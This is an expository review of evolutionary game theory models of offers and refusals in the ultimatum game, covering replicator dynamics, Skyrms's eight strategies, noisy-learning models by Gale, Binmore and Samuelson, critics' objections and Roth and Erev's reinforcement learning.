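# The Evolution of Offers and Refusals in the Ultimatum Game and Related Bargaining Games

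## The ultimatum game and why selection seems to favour low offers

The ultimatum game is a bargaining game in which two players must agree on how to divide a sum of money. One player, the proposer, makes a single offer, and the other, the responder, can only accept or refuse it. If the responder accepts, each player receives the share the proposer named. If the responder refuses, both get nothing.

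Economists brought the game into the laboratory in the early 1980s, and it became a standard test of whether people care only about their own gains. Many responders refused offers that gave them only a small share. Economists, biologists and philosophers have since built evolutionary models to explain these refusals, along with models of related games in which both players claim a share at the same time. The players in these models don't need to reason about the game. Strategies that earn more become more common through inheritance or imitation, and the modeller tracks which offers and refusals remain in the population. But a responder who refuses an offer gives up money, so one would expect selection to remove refusals.

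### Many equilibria, only one without empty threats

Take a sum of 10, with offers in whole units from 1 upwards. The proposer's strategy is an offer, written p. The responder's strategy is a minimum acceptable offer, written q: the responder takes q or more and refuses anything lower. (In most of the models p and q are shares of the whole, so an offer of 4 out of 10 is p = 0.4.)

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Suppose the responder's minimum is 5 and the proposer offers 5. A proposer who cut the offer to 4 would be refused and lose 5, and one who raised it to 6 would give away an extra unit. The responder can't gain by changing either. Lowering the minimum to 3 would leave the offer at 5, and raising it to 6 would turn a gain of 5 into zero. The same reasoning applies to other matching offers and minimums, such as an offer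 of 2 with a minimum of 2, or an offer of 9 with a minimum of 9. In *Learning To Be Imperfect*, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) used a sum of 40 units and counted forty equilibria of this kind, one for each possible offer.

Most of these equilibria rest on a threat. A responder with a minimum of 5 plans to refuse 4, and this plan doesn't lower the responder's payoff as long as nobody offers 4. But if a proposer did offer 4, the responder would do better to accept it than to get nothing. A subgame-perfect equilibrium, a concept introduced by the economist Reinhard Selten, excludes such threats by requiring every choice to be the best available when the player makes it. One finds it by working backwards. A responder who chooses well at the last step accepts any positive amount, so the proposer offers the smallest, and only the pair (1, 1) is subgame perfect. If proposers may also offer nothing,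 there is another subgame-perfect equilibrium in which they do so and the responder, who gets nothing either way, accepts. Gale and colleagues point out that when players divide a dollar in whole cents, the responder never gets more than one cent in any subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Game theorists call refusing 4 a weakly dominated strategy because it never earns more than accepting 4, and it earns less whenever somebody makes the offer. Much of the evolutionary argument later in this report depends on that last condition.

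### Why it can pay to be unable to accept

A responder who really could not accept less than 5 would be better off than one who could, because the proposer would have to choose between giving 5 and getting nothing, and would give 5. This is the central idea of *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), in which the economist Thomas Schelling described bargaining power as "the power to bind oneself". Binding oneself in this way is usually called commitment. A device, rule or disposition ties a player to an action that would not be the best choice when the time comes to take it.

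Schelling gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 achieves little if the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

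The trick works only if the seller knows about the bet. Otherwise, Schelling observed, the buyer has merely given up room for manoeuvre. The seller might also find the third party and pay a modest sum to have the bet cancelled. Threats raise a further problem, because the person who makes one may not want to carry it out, either before the event or after it. That person could pretend to have a desire for revenge strong enough to outweigh the damage to themselves, but Schelling thought this option was most readily available to people who really are vengeful. His remark comes close to an evolutionary hypothesis, since a temper that makes a person refuse a low offer commits them as the bet does, without a third party who could be bought off.

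The idea of subgame perfection developed alongside the study of commitment. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces Selten's interest in such questions partly to Schelling, citing Selten's 1964 remark that the cooperative game theory of the day assumed away the problem of commitment. The subgame-perfect answer to the ultimatum game is therefore right for self-interested players who cannot commit themselves in advance, but it leaves open what happens when players can.

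### What people do

Real players do not behave like the pair (1, 1). *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) summarised experiments in which most proposers offered 40 to 50 per cent of the sum and about half of responders refused offers below 30 per cent. Larger reviews report similar average offers. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40 per cent, with 16 per cent of offers refused. *Ultimatum game* (Tisserand, 2014) put the average offer at 42.3 per cent. The most recent compilation, *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026), gives a mean minimum acceptable offer of 27.1 per cent, well below what proposers typically give. An equal split is the most common offer, and fewer than 4 per cent of offers are a tenth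 of the sum or less.

### Selection, mutation and drift

The standard description of selection in these models is the replicator equation. The derivation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) starts from a large population in which individuals meet at random. Let xᵢ be the share of the population that uses strategy i, πᵢ the average payoff of that strategy, and π̄ the average payoff of everyone. In the next generation the strategy's share is xᵢπᵢ/π̄. A strategy with a fifth of the population and a payoff 10 per cent above average thus rises from 20 to 22 per cent. Subtracting the old share from the new one gives the change, and when changes are small one can treat time as continuous:

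dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)

(The full derivation also divides the right-hand side by π̄. In a single population this division affects only the speed of change, and many modellers leave it out.) The equation suits biological reproduction, and also imitation if people tend to copy those who do well.

A strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, however well it would have done, so the equation can't introduce new strategies. They come from mutation, which occurs when an offspring or imitator ends up with a different strategy from the one it copied. Global mutation draws the new strategy from the whole range of possibilities, while local mutation keeps it close to the old one.

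The other property is that selection does not change the ratio between two strategies with equal payoffs. In a real, finite population, chance changes that ratio, a process called drift. Drift can carry a population away from a Nash equilibrium, because the definition of a Nash equilibrium allows a player who switches strategies to do equally well. The encyclopedia's example is a game in which two users of a new strategy earn 2 each when they meet, while every other pairing earns 1 each. A population using only the old strategy is in equilibrium, and a single user of the new strategy earns the same as everyone else. Once chance produces a second user, the two can meet and earn 2 each, and the new strategy can begin to spread.

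### The two-offer game

The equations become hard to follow with a range of offers, so Nowak and colleagues limit the game to two, a high offer h and a low offer l, both less than half of a sum of 1. Each individual plays both roles equally often and has a strategy for each. Proposers know nothing about the responders they meet, although later in the paper Nowak and colleagues consider a version in which proposers sometimes do.

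Two possible offers and two possible minimums make four strategies. A low player (l, l) offers the low share and accepts either. A fair player (h, h) offers the high share and refuses the low one. A lenient player (h, l) offers the high share but accepts either. A grasping player (l, h) offers the low share but refuses to accept it. The table gives the payoff to the strategy in each row from one game as proposer and one as responder, with the values for h = 0.4 and l = 0.1.

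| Strategy (offer, minimum) | Against low | Against lenient | Against fair | Against grasping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (l, l) | 1 | 1 − l + h = 1.3 | h = 0.4 | l = 0.1 |
| Lenient (h, l) | 1 − h + l = 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 − h + l = 0.7 |
| Fair (h, h) | 1 − h = 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 − h = 0.6 |
| Grasping (l, h) | 1 − l = 0.9 | 1 − l + h = 1.3 | h = 0.4 | 0 |

When a low player meets a fair player, for instance, the fair player refuses the low player's offer of 0.1, and neither earns anything from it. The low player accepts the fair player's offer of 0.4, so the low player earns 0.4 and the fair player keeps 0.6.

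Grasping players never earn more than low players, and they earn less against anyone who makes low offers, so they become rarer relative to low players. We can therefore set them aside and focus on the contests among the other three types.

First consider a population of only low and fair players, with a fraction f of fair ones. A low player earns 1 from each low partner and 0.4 from each fair one, an average of 1 − 0.6f. A fair player earns 0.6 from each low partner and 1 from each fair one, an average of 0.6 + 0.4f. The two averages are equal at f = 0.4. If more than 40 per cent of the population is fair, fair players do better and take over; below that threshold, low players do. In general, the threshold equals h, whatever the value of l, so a higher fair offer needs a larger share of fair players before it can spread.

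On this evidence fairness looks secure once it is common. Low players would have to become numerous before they could spread in a population of fair players, and high offers can remain the better choice even when only some responders refuse low ones. Suppose that everyone offers 0.4, and that fair responders refuse low offers while lenient ones accept them. A proposer who switches to 0.1 gains 0.3 if the responder accepts and loses 0.6 if the responder refuses, so the switch pays only if acceptances are more than twice as common as refusals. Proposers therefore have no reason to switch as long as at least a third of responders refuse low offers. For a high offer h and a low offer l, this threshold is (h − l)/(1 − l). Under the replicator equation alone, a population can come to rest at any mixture of fair and lenient players that meets this condition.

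### How refusals drift away

Fair and lenient players differ only in their response to a low offer, which fair players refuse and lenient players accept. If nobody makes low offers, both types earn 1 against each other and against themselves, so selection does not change their proportions. Drift may still raise or lower the share of fair players. An increase gives no lasting protection, because an entirely fair population is just as open to drift as a mixed one. If the share falls below one third, low offers earn more than fair ones and selection favours them.

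The ratio of lenient to fair players also wanders with a bias in favour of the lenient ones, because mutation occasionally introduces a player who makes low offers. Against such a player, a lenient responder gets 0.1 and a fair one gets nothing. The difference between their average payoffs is l times the share of the population that makes low offers. This difference is never negative, so low offers always shift the ratio towards lenient players, and nothing in the model selects in the other direction.

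A single arrival of low players has a small effect. Suppose half of a high-offering population is fair, refusing low offers, and the other half is lenient, accepting them. Low players then arrive and make up 1 per cent. They earn about 0.85 against an average close to 1, so they die out. While they last, though, lenient players earn slightly more than fair ones, and by the time the low players have gone, the fair players' share has fallen from 50 per cent to about 49.8. Later arrivals reduce it by more, because low players take longer to disappear when there are fewer fair players. If the replicator equation governs everything between arrivals, roughly fifty arrivals of this size reduce the fair players to a third. After that, low players spread at the expense of lenient ones, whom they out-earn in any mixture of the two, and take over the whole population.

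There is no comparable way back from a population of low players, where everyone earns 1 and a newcomer earns 0.6 by being fair, 0.7 by being lenient or 0.9 by being grasping. Selection works against all three from the start. It also protects a fair population against low offers, but not against lenience. Nowak and colleagues concluded that the low strategy must eventually reach fixation, meaning that everybody uses it.

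Results from a game with two offers may not hold in a game with many. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* argues that such reduced games are more useful when modellers relate them explicitly to the full game than when they substitute them for it. In this case, allowing the full range of offers led to the same result. Nowak and colleagues simulated 100 players, each with an offer p and a minimum acceptable offer q, who reproduced in proportion to their payoffs and passed on both numbers with a random change of at most 0.005. When proposers had no information about responders, average offers and average minimums both settled close to zero. They did not reach exactly zero because mutation keeps the population varied, and the best reply to a varied population is to offer slightly more than nothing.

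Still, selection against refusals is weak. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, illustrate this with a sum of 10. A responder who refuses an offer of 1 loses 1, while a proposer whose offer of 1 is refused loses 8 if an offer of 2 would have been accepted. Selection therefore acts much faster against low offers than against refusals, and once the low offers have gone it hardly acts on responders at all. Small additions to the model can therefore matter a good deal. Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok (2005), in *Replicator dynamics with mutations for games with a continuous strategy space*, found that adding even a little mutation to the replicator equation for the full game left the average offer well above zero.

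Refusals might persist if low offers became so rare that selection almost stopped removing refusers, or if mutation produced new refusers as fast as selection removed them. In both cases, refusing would still be a slight handicap. It could become an advantage only if a responder's refusals changed the offers that the responder later received, but in the game as described so far, proposers cannot know whom they face.

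## Skyrms's model: refusals that survive because they are rarely tested

Costly refusals can survive without ever becoming an advantage if low offers disappear before selection has removed everyone who would refuse them. The philosopher Brian Skyrms described this process in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996, revised 2014). Hobbes and Rawls had asked what contract rational people would agree to, but Skyrms followed Hume and Rousseau in asking how existing arrangements could have evolved. He thought the two questions can have different answers because natural selection does not always weed out irrational behaviour, and the ultimatum game is one of his examples.

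### Sequential rationality

The book's second chapter, *Fairness and commitment* (Skyrms, 2014), illustrates the problem of threats with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, where the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine that will destroy all human life if an enemy attacks. After an attack, the Soviet leaders would want to switch the machine off, because the machine would only make their situation worse. An enemy who foresaw this would have no reason to fear it. The builders therefore designed the machine to go off if anyone tampered with it, so that even the Soviet leaders could not switch it off.

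A plan is sequentially rational if each choice in it would be the best one available when the player had to make it, even at points the player never expects to reach. The first edition called this "modular rationality" because one can test each part of a plan separately. In the ultimatum game, sequential rationality rules out the same threats as subgame perfection, so a plan to refuse 1 out of 10 fails the test even if every proposer offers 5.

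Skyrms (2008), in *Commitment*, an essay that opens with the same film, cites a thought experiment by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Kahn began discussions of massive retaliation by asking people to assume that the president had just learned of a huge bomb dropped on New York. By then the threat has failed to deter, so retaliation would be worthwhile only for what it achieved from that moment on.

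Like the bet in Schelling's house sale, the doomsday machine works only if the other side knows about it. Skyrms observes that a responder who could announce a minimum acceptable offer at the start would become the one giving the ultimatum. But in his evolutionary model, players don't know each other's plans in advance, so refusers gain nothing from deterrence and something else must explain why they survive.

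### The eight strategies

The players divide a sum of 10, and the proposer offers either 5 or 1. The responder decides separately whether to accept each offer, which gives four ways of responding: accept both, refuse both, accept only the 5, or accept only the 1. The two-offer game of Nowak and colleagues excluded the last of these, because a responder with a minimum acceptable offer never refuses a high offer while accepting a low one. Combining the two offers with the four ways of responding gives eight strategies, four of which have names.

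The last column of the table shows what each strategy earns from one game as proposer and one as responder when all eight are equally common.

| Strategy | Offers | Reply to 5 | Reply to 1 | Initial payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamesman | 1 | accept | accept | 7.5 |
| (unnamed) | 1 | accept | refuse | 7.0 |
| Easy Rider | 5 | accept | accept | 5.5 |
| Fairman | 5 | accept | refuse | 5.0 |
| Mad Dog | 1 | refuse | accept | 5.0 |
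| (unnamed) | 1 | refuse | refuse | 4.5 |
| (unnamed) | 5 | refuse | accept | 3.0 |
| (unnamed) | 5 | refuse | refuse | 2.5 |

Gamesman follows the theory of sequential rationality, accepting any offer and expecting others to do the same. Fairman and Easy Rider are the fair and lenient players of the two-offer game, with the high offer now set at half. Easy Rider benefits when Fairman's refusals discourage low offers, but never loses a payoff by refusing an offer himself. Mad Dog makes and accepts low offers but refuses an equal split. Neither fairness nor self-interest justifies this strategy, so its survival would show that a strategy can survive without having any merit.

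### Why Mad Dog survives

At the start, half of the responders accept each offer. A low offer earns the proposer 4.5 on average and an equal offer earns 2.5, so equal offers become rarer.

Mad Dog and Gamesman make the same offer and give the same reply to a low offer. They differ only when somebody offers them 5, which Gamesman takes and Mad Dog refuses. Mad Dog's disadvantage is therefore 5 multiplied by the share of the population that makes equal offers. At the start, when half the players make equal offers, the disadvantage is 2.5. It falls to 0.5 when 10 per cent make them, and to 0.05 at 1 per cent. Once nobody offers half, Mad Dog and Gamesman earn the same, and selection no longer changes their proportions.

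Mad Dog survives because equal offers disappear faster than it does. The replicator dynamics take the population from equal shares of all eight strategies to about 87 per cent Gamesman and 13 per cent Mad Dog. Mad Dog ends with almost its initial share of 12.5 per cent, although Gamesman did better throughout.

Fairman can survive in the same way if the population starts with a different mix of strategies. Suppose 40 per cent are Fairman, 32 per cent Gamesman and 10 per cent Easy Rider. Another 10 per cent make low offers but refuse them, and the four remaining strategies have 2 per cent each. Now 54 per cent of responders refuse a low offer, so making one brings in 4.14 on average. An equal offer, which 92 per cent accept, brings in 4.6, so this time low offers become less common.

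As long as some players make low offers, Easy Rider earns more than Fairman, just as lenient players earned more than fair ones. Its advantage is 0.46 at the start, and it becomes more common relative to Fairman. But the advantage shrinks to nothing as low offers disappear, and the population settles at about 56 per cent Fairman and 44 per cent Easy Rider. By then everyone offers half, so nobody has to refuse anything.

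Both outcomes support Skyrms's conclusion in his preface that evolution may not eliminate behaviour that punishes unfair offers, even when punishing leaves the punisher worse off. They are much weaker support for a fair outcome. When all strategies are equally common at the start, fair offers die out. The run that ends with everyone offering half starts with a population in which most people already refuse low offers, and the model doesn't explain how refusing became so common. Skyrms distinguishes cases where he can explain how something could have evolved from cases where he thinks it must have, and fair offers in the ultimatum game are among the first.

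### Trembles, recombination and mutation

These refusals survive because certain offers disappear completely. Skyrms's chapter then considers three processes that might bring those offers back: trembles, recombination and mutation. The effects of these processes follow from the payoffs above.

Selten introduced the idea of a trembling hand, meaning that players occasionally make a move they did not intend. Steady trembles undo both results. Suppose proposers make the wrong offer one time in a hundred. In a population of Fairman and Easy Rider, 1 per cent of offers are then low, and Easy Rider earns 0.01 more than Fairman per round. This small advantage persists, so if players reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, Fairman's share falls from 56 per cent to 44 per cent in roughly 500 generations. That is about the level at which low offers become profitable, because a proposer who offers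 1 risks losing 5 to gain 4. Any remaining Gamesmen can then spread. Trembles remove Mad Dog faster, since he loses 5 on each mistaken equal offer, while Fairman loses only 1 on each mistaken low offer.

Recombination does less damage. A newcomer takes its way of proposing from one player and its way of responding from another, as a child inherits genes from two parents. Skyrms sees a cultural counterpart in the recombination of complex thoughts and strategies. If everyone already makes the same offer, this mixing creates no new strategies. A cross between Fairman and Easy Rider is always one or the other, and the same is true of Gamesman and Mad Dog, so both final populations survive recombination.

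Recombination can change which outcome the population reaches. In a population of only Gamesman and Fairman, each earns 10 from meeting its own kind and 5 from meeting the other, so whichever is more common takes over. Recombining the two strategies produces Easy Riders, who accept the low offers that Fairman refuses and so reduce the share of refusers. If the offering and responding halves of the strategies are completely shuffled every generation and selection is gradual, Fairman must make up about 61 per cent of the starting population to keep low offers from winning, compared with 50 per cent without recombination.

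Mutation, which in cultural evolution means spontaneously trying new behaviour, has opposite effects on Mad Dog and Fairman. Suppose that a very small fraction of each generation adopts one of the eight strategies at random. In a population of Gamesman and Mad Dog, some of these newcomers offer half, which puts Mad Dog at a disadvantage, but others are new Mad Dogs. The two effects balance at about 80 per cent Gamesman and 20 per cent Mad Dog, which makes Mad Dog more common than it was without mutation. Doubling the mutation rate doubles both effects, so the balance stays the same as long as mutation is rare.

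Fairman is less lucky. Random newcomers include as many Easy Riders as Fairmen, which pulls the population towards equal numbers of the two. The newcomers who make low offers give Easy Rider a further advantage, and this is enough to push refusals below the 44 per cent that keeps low offers unprofitable. Low offers then take over, and fair ones can't return, because proposing an equal split earns at most 5 among people who would all have accepted 1. (The result can be different if responders' behaviour is noisier than proposers'.)

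A weakly dominated strategy thus survives more robustly than fairness does. Rare, uniform mutation keeps Mad Dog in the population indefinitely, while Fairman's survival depends on a favourable starting population and the continued absence of low offers. Drift, which the replicator equation omits, also threatens Fairman's survival.

### Norms and the framing of situations

The second edition adds experiments by anthropologists, who found that play in the ultimatum game varied greatly across small-scale societies. Skyrms connects this variety with the framing of social norms, an idea that the first edition only hinted at and that he later modelled with the philosopher Kevin Zollman. On this view, people have norms for broad kinds of situation, and how they see a new situation determines which norm they apply. Few people have ever faced an anonymous ultimatum. One person might treat it as sharing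 food and another as haggling with a trader, so they could make different offers even though the payoffs are identical.

Framing also changes how selection acts on refusals. If a single norm governs many kinds of encounter, its success depends on what its followers earn across all of them. Suppose a norm of insisting on half applies both to ultimatums and to bargains in which both sides claim a share at the same time. One encounter in ten is an ultimatum with a low offer, and refusing it forfeits 1. Followers of the norm still do better overall if they earn just 0.2 more than followers of rival norms in each of the other nine encounters, a total gain of 1.8. Refusals could then last even if people had to make them regularly, because gains elsewhere would outweigh the loss.

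This makes framing a more promising explanation of real refusals than the eight-strategy model, in which refusals last only when they are hardly ever needed. But researchers can explain almost any behaviour by choosing a suitable frame after seeing the results. To test this explanation, they would need to find out how people in a given society classify the game before watching them play it.

### Objections from the 1999 symposium

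*Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* published a symposium on the book in 1999. In his commentary, *Games Social Animals Play* (Kitcher, 1999), the philosopher Philip Kitcher objected that the payoffs leave out most of what matters to a social animal. Chimpanzees and bonobos depend on allies for food and protection. They play in front of others, who can see how each one behaves and choose allies accordingly. A good ally is strong and reliable, and doesn't ask for much.

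Kitcher applied this to the ultimatum game by imagining two animals that team up to win food neither could have won alone. The stronger one then proposes how to divide it. Strong animals will look for undemanding partners, so a weak animal may do best to accept poor offers and be chosen more often. If accepting 1 gets it chosen six times, it receives 6 in total, while an animal that insists on 5 and is chosen once receives only 5.

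Schelling's argument for commitment assumed that the other side had no one else to deal with. If proposers can choose their partners, they may leave out a known refuser. Kitcher said he had not analysed the dynamics of this amended game, so his argument doesn't show that refusals would disappear. But it gives good reason to doubt that the payoff from a single game measures what a player really gains or loses by refusing.

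He also distinguished behaviour from the attitudes that go with it. In his example, selection removes a greedy player from a population that divides things equally, but this doesn't explain why the others would resent greed. Likewise, Fairman players in the ultimatum model refuse low offers, but nothing in the model makes them regard those offers as wrongs.

Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999), in *Models and Reality*, questioned whether human ancestors ever played such games. The ultimatum game requires a proposer with no reputation to maintain, which is hard to reconcile with life in small bands. They also asked whether people pass these strategies on, through genes or learning, and suggested that researchers could investigate this today because experimental subjects do not all behave alike. In a footnote, they suggested that the models could instead be read as explaining why people come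 to value things other than material gain. On that reading, a person who prefers nothing to a tenth of the total makes the best choice by refusing, given their own preferences, so there is no failure of sequential rationality to explain.

In *Reply to critics*, Skyrms (1999) defended the replicator dynamics as a model of cultural evolution, in which strategies pass from person to person by imitation, and argued that evolutionary models explain observed behaviour better than rational choice models. Kitcher's objection is harder to answer by appealing to imitation, because people who copy the successful would copy undemanding responders if those responders were the ones who found partners.

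## Noisy learners: the model of Gale, Binmore and Samuelson

Refusals in Skyrms's model last only as long as certain offers stay absent. Gale and colleagues asked whether refusals could also survive while proposers kept making low offers. They found that refusals can survive if responders make mistakes often enough compared with proposers. Those mistakes produce new refusers to replace the ones that selection removes, so low offers continue to do worse than higher ones.

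### Two populations and their errors

The players divide 40 units. Offers and minimum acceptable offers are whole numbers from 1 to 40. Proposers and responders form two separate, infinitely large populations, whereas Skyrms's players took both roles.

Let xᵢ be the share of proposers who offer i, and yⱼ the share of responders whose minimum is j. Responders with a minimum of i or less accept an offer of i, so that offer earns its proposer an average of

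πᵢ = (40 − i)(y₁ + y₂ + … + yᵢ)

A responder with a minimum of j collects every offer of j or more, and earns an average of

ρⱼ = j·xⱼ + (j + 1)·xⱼ₊₁ + … + 40·x₄₀

With π̄ and ρ̄ as the average payoffs of all proposers and all responders, the two populations change as follows:

dxᵢ/dt = (1 − δ₁)xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄) + δ₁(θᵢ − xᵢ)

dyⱼ/dt = (1 − δ₂)yⱼ(ρⱼ − ρ̄) + δ₂(ψⱼ − yⱼ)

The first term on each right-hand side is the replicator equation, slightly slowed, and the second is noise. A fraction δ₁ of proposers learn incorrectly, and a proportion θᵢ of these end up offering i, so noise pulls xᵢ towards θᵢ. For responders, the corresponding quantities are δ₂ and ψⱼ. Most of the calculations assume uniform errors, with every θᵢ and ψⱼ equal to 1/40.

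These equations describe learning rather than biological reproduction. From time to time a player compares their payoff with an aspiration level that varies at random, and if the payoff falls short, they copy the strategy of a random member of their own population. High payoffs fall short less often, so successful strategies spread as the replicator equation describes. The noise arises because people play many games and can't give all of them their full attention, so they sometimes play the ultimatum game out of a habit that suits a different game.

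Gale and colleagues started both populations with all forty strategies equally common and ran the equations until nothing changed. By then almost every proposer was making the same offer. The table gives this offer for each combination of noise levels.

| Responders' noise | Proposers' noise: none | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
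| 0.001 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

Offers settle at 9 out of 40, or 22.5 per cent, when responders are at least ten times as noisy as proposers, and at 7 when both are equally noisy. When proposers are ten times noisier than responders, offers fall to 2 or 3. With an even larger difference, they fall to 1, the subgame-perfect offer.

Offers also reach 9 when nobody makes errors. At the start, an offer of 20 does best because half the responders accept it, which earns the proposer 10 on average, while an offer of 1 earns less than 1. Responders with low minimums do best because they turn down the least money. Minimums therefore fall, and the most profitable offer falls with them. But the lowest offers have been dying out from the beginning, so the responders who would refuse them lose little, as in Skyrms's model, and offers stop falling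 at 9.

### Why the balance of noise matters

Once nearly everyone offers 9, a responder earns almost the same with any minimum from 1 to 9. Selection among these minimums is therefore weak, so noise determines how common each one is. If noise were the only influence, a ninth of responders would hold each one. Minimums above 9 stay rare because a responder who refuses the usual offer loses 9 every time.

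A proposer who offers 9 of the 40 units keeps 31. Cutting the offer to 8 would gain the proposer one unit if the responder accepts and lose 31 if the responder refuses, so the cut lowers the proposer's average payoff if more than one responder in 32 refuses it. If the smallest offers that responders accept are spread evenly from 1 to 9, one responder in nine would refuse 8. A cut to 5 would gain four units if accepted, but four responders in nine would refuse it.

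Noise among proposers works against this by producing stray low offers, which responders lose money by refusing. The more low offers there are, the faster selection removes refusers, and the more responder noise is needed to replace them. The ratio of the two noise levels therefore matters much more than their size. Along the table's diagonal, where the two levels are equal, the offer stays at 7 as both fall from 0.1 to 0.0001.

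### Mistakes that depend on what is at stake

Why should responders be noisier? Gale and colleagues argue that people attend more closely to a game when more depends on how they play it. Low offers leave responders with little to gain or lose, while proposers still have most of the sum at stake. To build this into the model, they let each side's noise level depend on its stakes:

δ = αβ/(α + λ)

Here λ is the difference between the best and worst average payoffs available to that side. The constant β is the noise level when nothing is at stake, and α controls how quickly noise falls as the stakes rise.

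Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.1, and that everyone offers 9. Payoffs can then range from zero to 31 for a proposer and from zero to 9 for a responder, and the formula gives noise levels of about 0.003 for proposers and 0.01 for responders. If everyone offered 1 instead, the maximum payoffs would be 39 and 1, and responders would be twenty times as noisy as proposers. Responders' noise is therefore highest relative to proposers' near the subgame-perfect equilibrium. Gale and colleagues tried sixteen combinations of α and β, and offers settled at 9 in all of them, although responders ended up only two to three and a half times as noisy as proposers.

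The starting point made a larger difference. In another 1,600 runs, all proposers began with the same offer and all responders began with the same minimum. When both started at 10 or more, offers nearly always ended at 10. When responders started at 4 and proposers at 4 or more, offers ended at 4.

Offers also depend on the kind of error, falling when errors favour very low minimums and rising when they favour somewhat higher ones. But it made almost no difference when up to 95 per cent of errors led to an equal split of 20. A responder who insists on 20 when proposers offer 9 earns nothing, so selection removes such responders about as fast as errors create them. Gale and colleagues warned against attaching much importance to the figure of 20 per cent, since a different specification would have produced a different number.

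### The chain-store version

To see exactly how much noisier responders must be, Gale and colleagues reduced the game to two offers. This version has the same structure as Selten's chain-store game, in which a competitor decides whether to enter a shop's market. If the competitor enters, the shop can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. Staying out corresponds to a high offer and entering to a low one.

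A high offer gives each player 2, and the responder always accepts it. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts, and nothing to either if not. Let x be the share of proposers who make high offers and y the share of responders who accept low ones. Without noise,

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − x)

High offers earn proposers more as long as y is below two thirds, but any low offers raise y, as in the two-offer game of Nowak and colleagues. The model then adds noise that pulls both shares towards one half. We consider the case where almost all offers are high.

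Selection removes low offers at a rate of (1 − x)(2 − 3y), and noise creates them at a rate of about δ₁/2. These balance when the share of low offers, 1 − x, is δ₁/[2(2 − 3y)]. Among responders, selection raises y at a rate of y(1 − y)(1 − x), while noise lowers it at a rate of δ₂(y − ½). Both populations are at rest when

δ₂/δ₁ = y(1 − y)/[(2 − 3y)(2y − 1)]

When the share of responders who accept low offers is between one half and two thirds, the right-hand side is never smaller than 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8. If responders are less than 5.8 times as noisy as proposers, there is no balance with high offers, and low offers take over. Above that ratio, a stable balance with high offers exists. At a ratio of ten, for example, 53 per cent of responders accept low offers and 47 per cent refuse them, so a low offer earns 1.59 on average, against 2 for a high one. Only the ratio appears in the formula,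 so the result holds however small the noise becomes.

The required ratio rises steeply as low offers become more tempting to proposers. With Skyrms's offers of 5 and 1 out of 10, the same calculation shows that responders must be about 18 times as noisy as proposers. If an accepted low offer paid the proposer 5 in the chain-store version, no ratio would be enough. Noise alone would make only half the responders refuse, so a low offer would still earn 2.5 on average. Only errors that favoured refusal could then protect high offers.

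### Where first offers come from

Like Skyrms, Gale and colleagues think that people arrive in the laboratory with norms from everyday life, not with forty equally common strategies. In everyday bargaining, refusing often makes sense. A customer who rejects a price may find a better one elsewhere, and a reputation for toughness can help in later bargaining. Few everyday encounters give one side as much power as an ultimatum does. Norms that developed in more balanced encounters should therefore give responders more than 20 per cent, so a group of new subjects should start from a point that leads to offers of 9 or 10.

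In this account, feelings of fairness result from habits rather than cause them. A responder who has learned to refuse a tenth of the sum may feel angry at such an offer and call it unfair. Gale and colleagues argue that the same responder would have given a different explanation if learning had led to a different equilibrium. They object that theorists who start from fairness can fit almost any result by choosing a suitable idea of what is fair. They admit that their own model has a similar weakness, because a modeller can adjust the starting point and the pattern of errors to suit the data.

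They expected this kind of equilibrium to last a long time but not forever. Random shocks should bring a population to the subgame-perfect equilibrium over what they called the ultralong run, though they doubted that any experiment would last long enough to show it.

### Behaviour along the way

Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, paid less attention to where learning ends. In their model, players don't observe or copy each other. Each player gives every strategy a weight and chooses it with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. After each round, the player adds the payoff to the weight of the strategy just used. Suppose a responder's weights add up to 10 and the strategy they use has a weight of 1. If they accept an offer of 4 out of 10, that weight rises to 5, and the chance of using the strategy again rises from 10 per cent to 36 per cent. The same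 payoff has less effect as the total grows, so learning slows down over time.

This rule makes responders slow to learn to accept low offers. Accepting 1 out of 10 adds only 1 to a responder's weight, while a successful offer of 4 adds 6 to a proposer's. Proposers give up very low offers before responders have learned to take them.

Roth and Erev compared three variants. The first drops any strategy whose probability falls below 1 per cent. The second shifts 5 per cent of each payoff to neighbouring strategies, which keeps players experimenting. The third does the same but also shrinks all weights by a thousandth each round, so that players gradually forget. Starting from random weights, the variants behaved much alike until around 10,000 rounds, when their differences became clear. After 100,000 rounds, the lowest offer was the most common in only 5 of 100 runs of the variant that drops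 strategies. In the variant with forgetting, offers had mostly fallen to 2 out of 10 by then, and all five of the runs that continued to a million rounds reached 1.

Roth and Erev tested the model on experiments in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States, in which each subject played ten ultimatum games against different opponents. The most common offer in the first round was half in all four countries. By the tenth it was 40 per cent in Israel, while it remained at half in Slovenia and the United States. Roth and Erev set the initial weights from the first two rounds in each country and ran the same learning rule for all of them. In the median Israeli simulation, the most common offer fell from half to 40 per cent within four rounds, while in the median Slovenian simulation it was still half after a thousand rounds.

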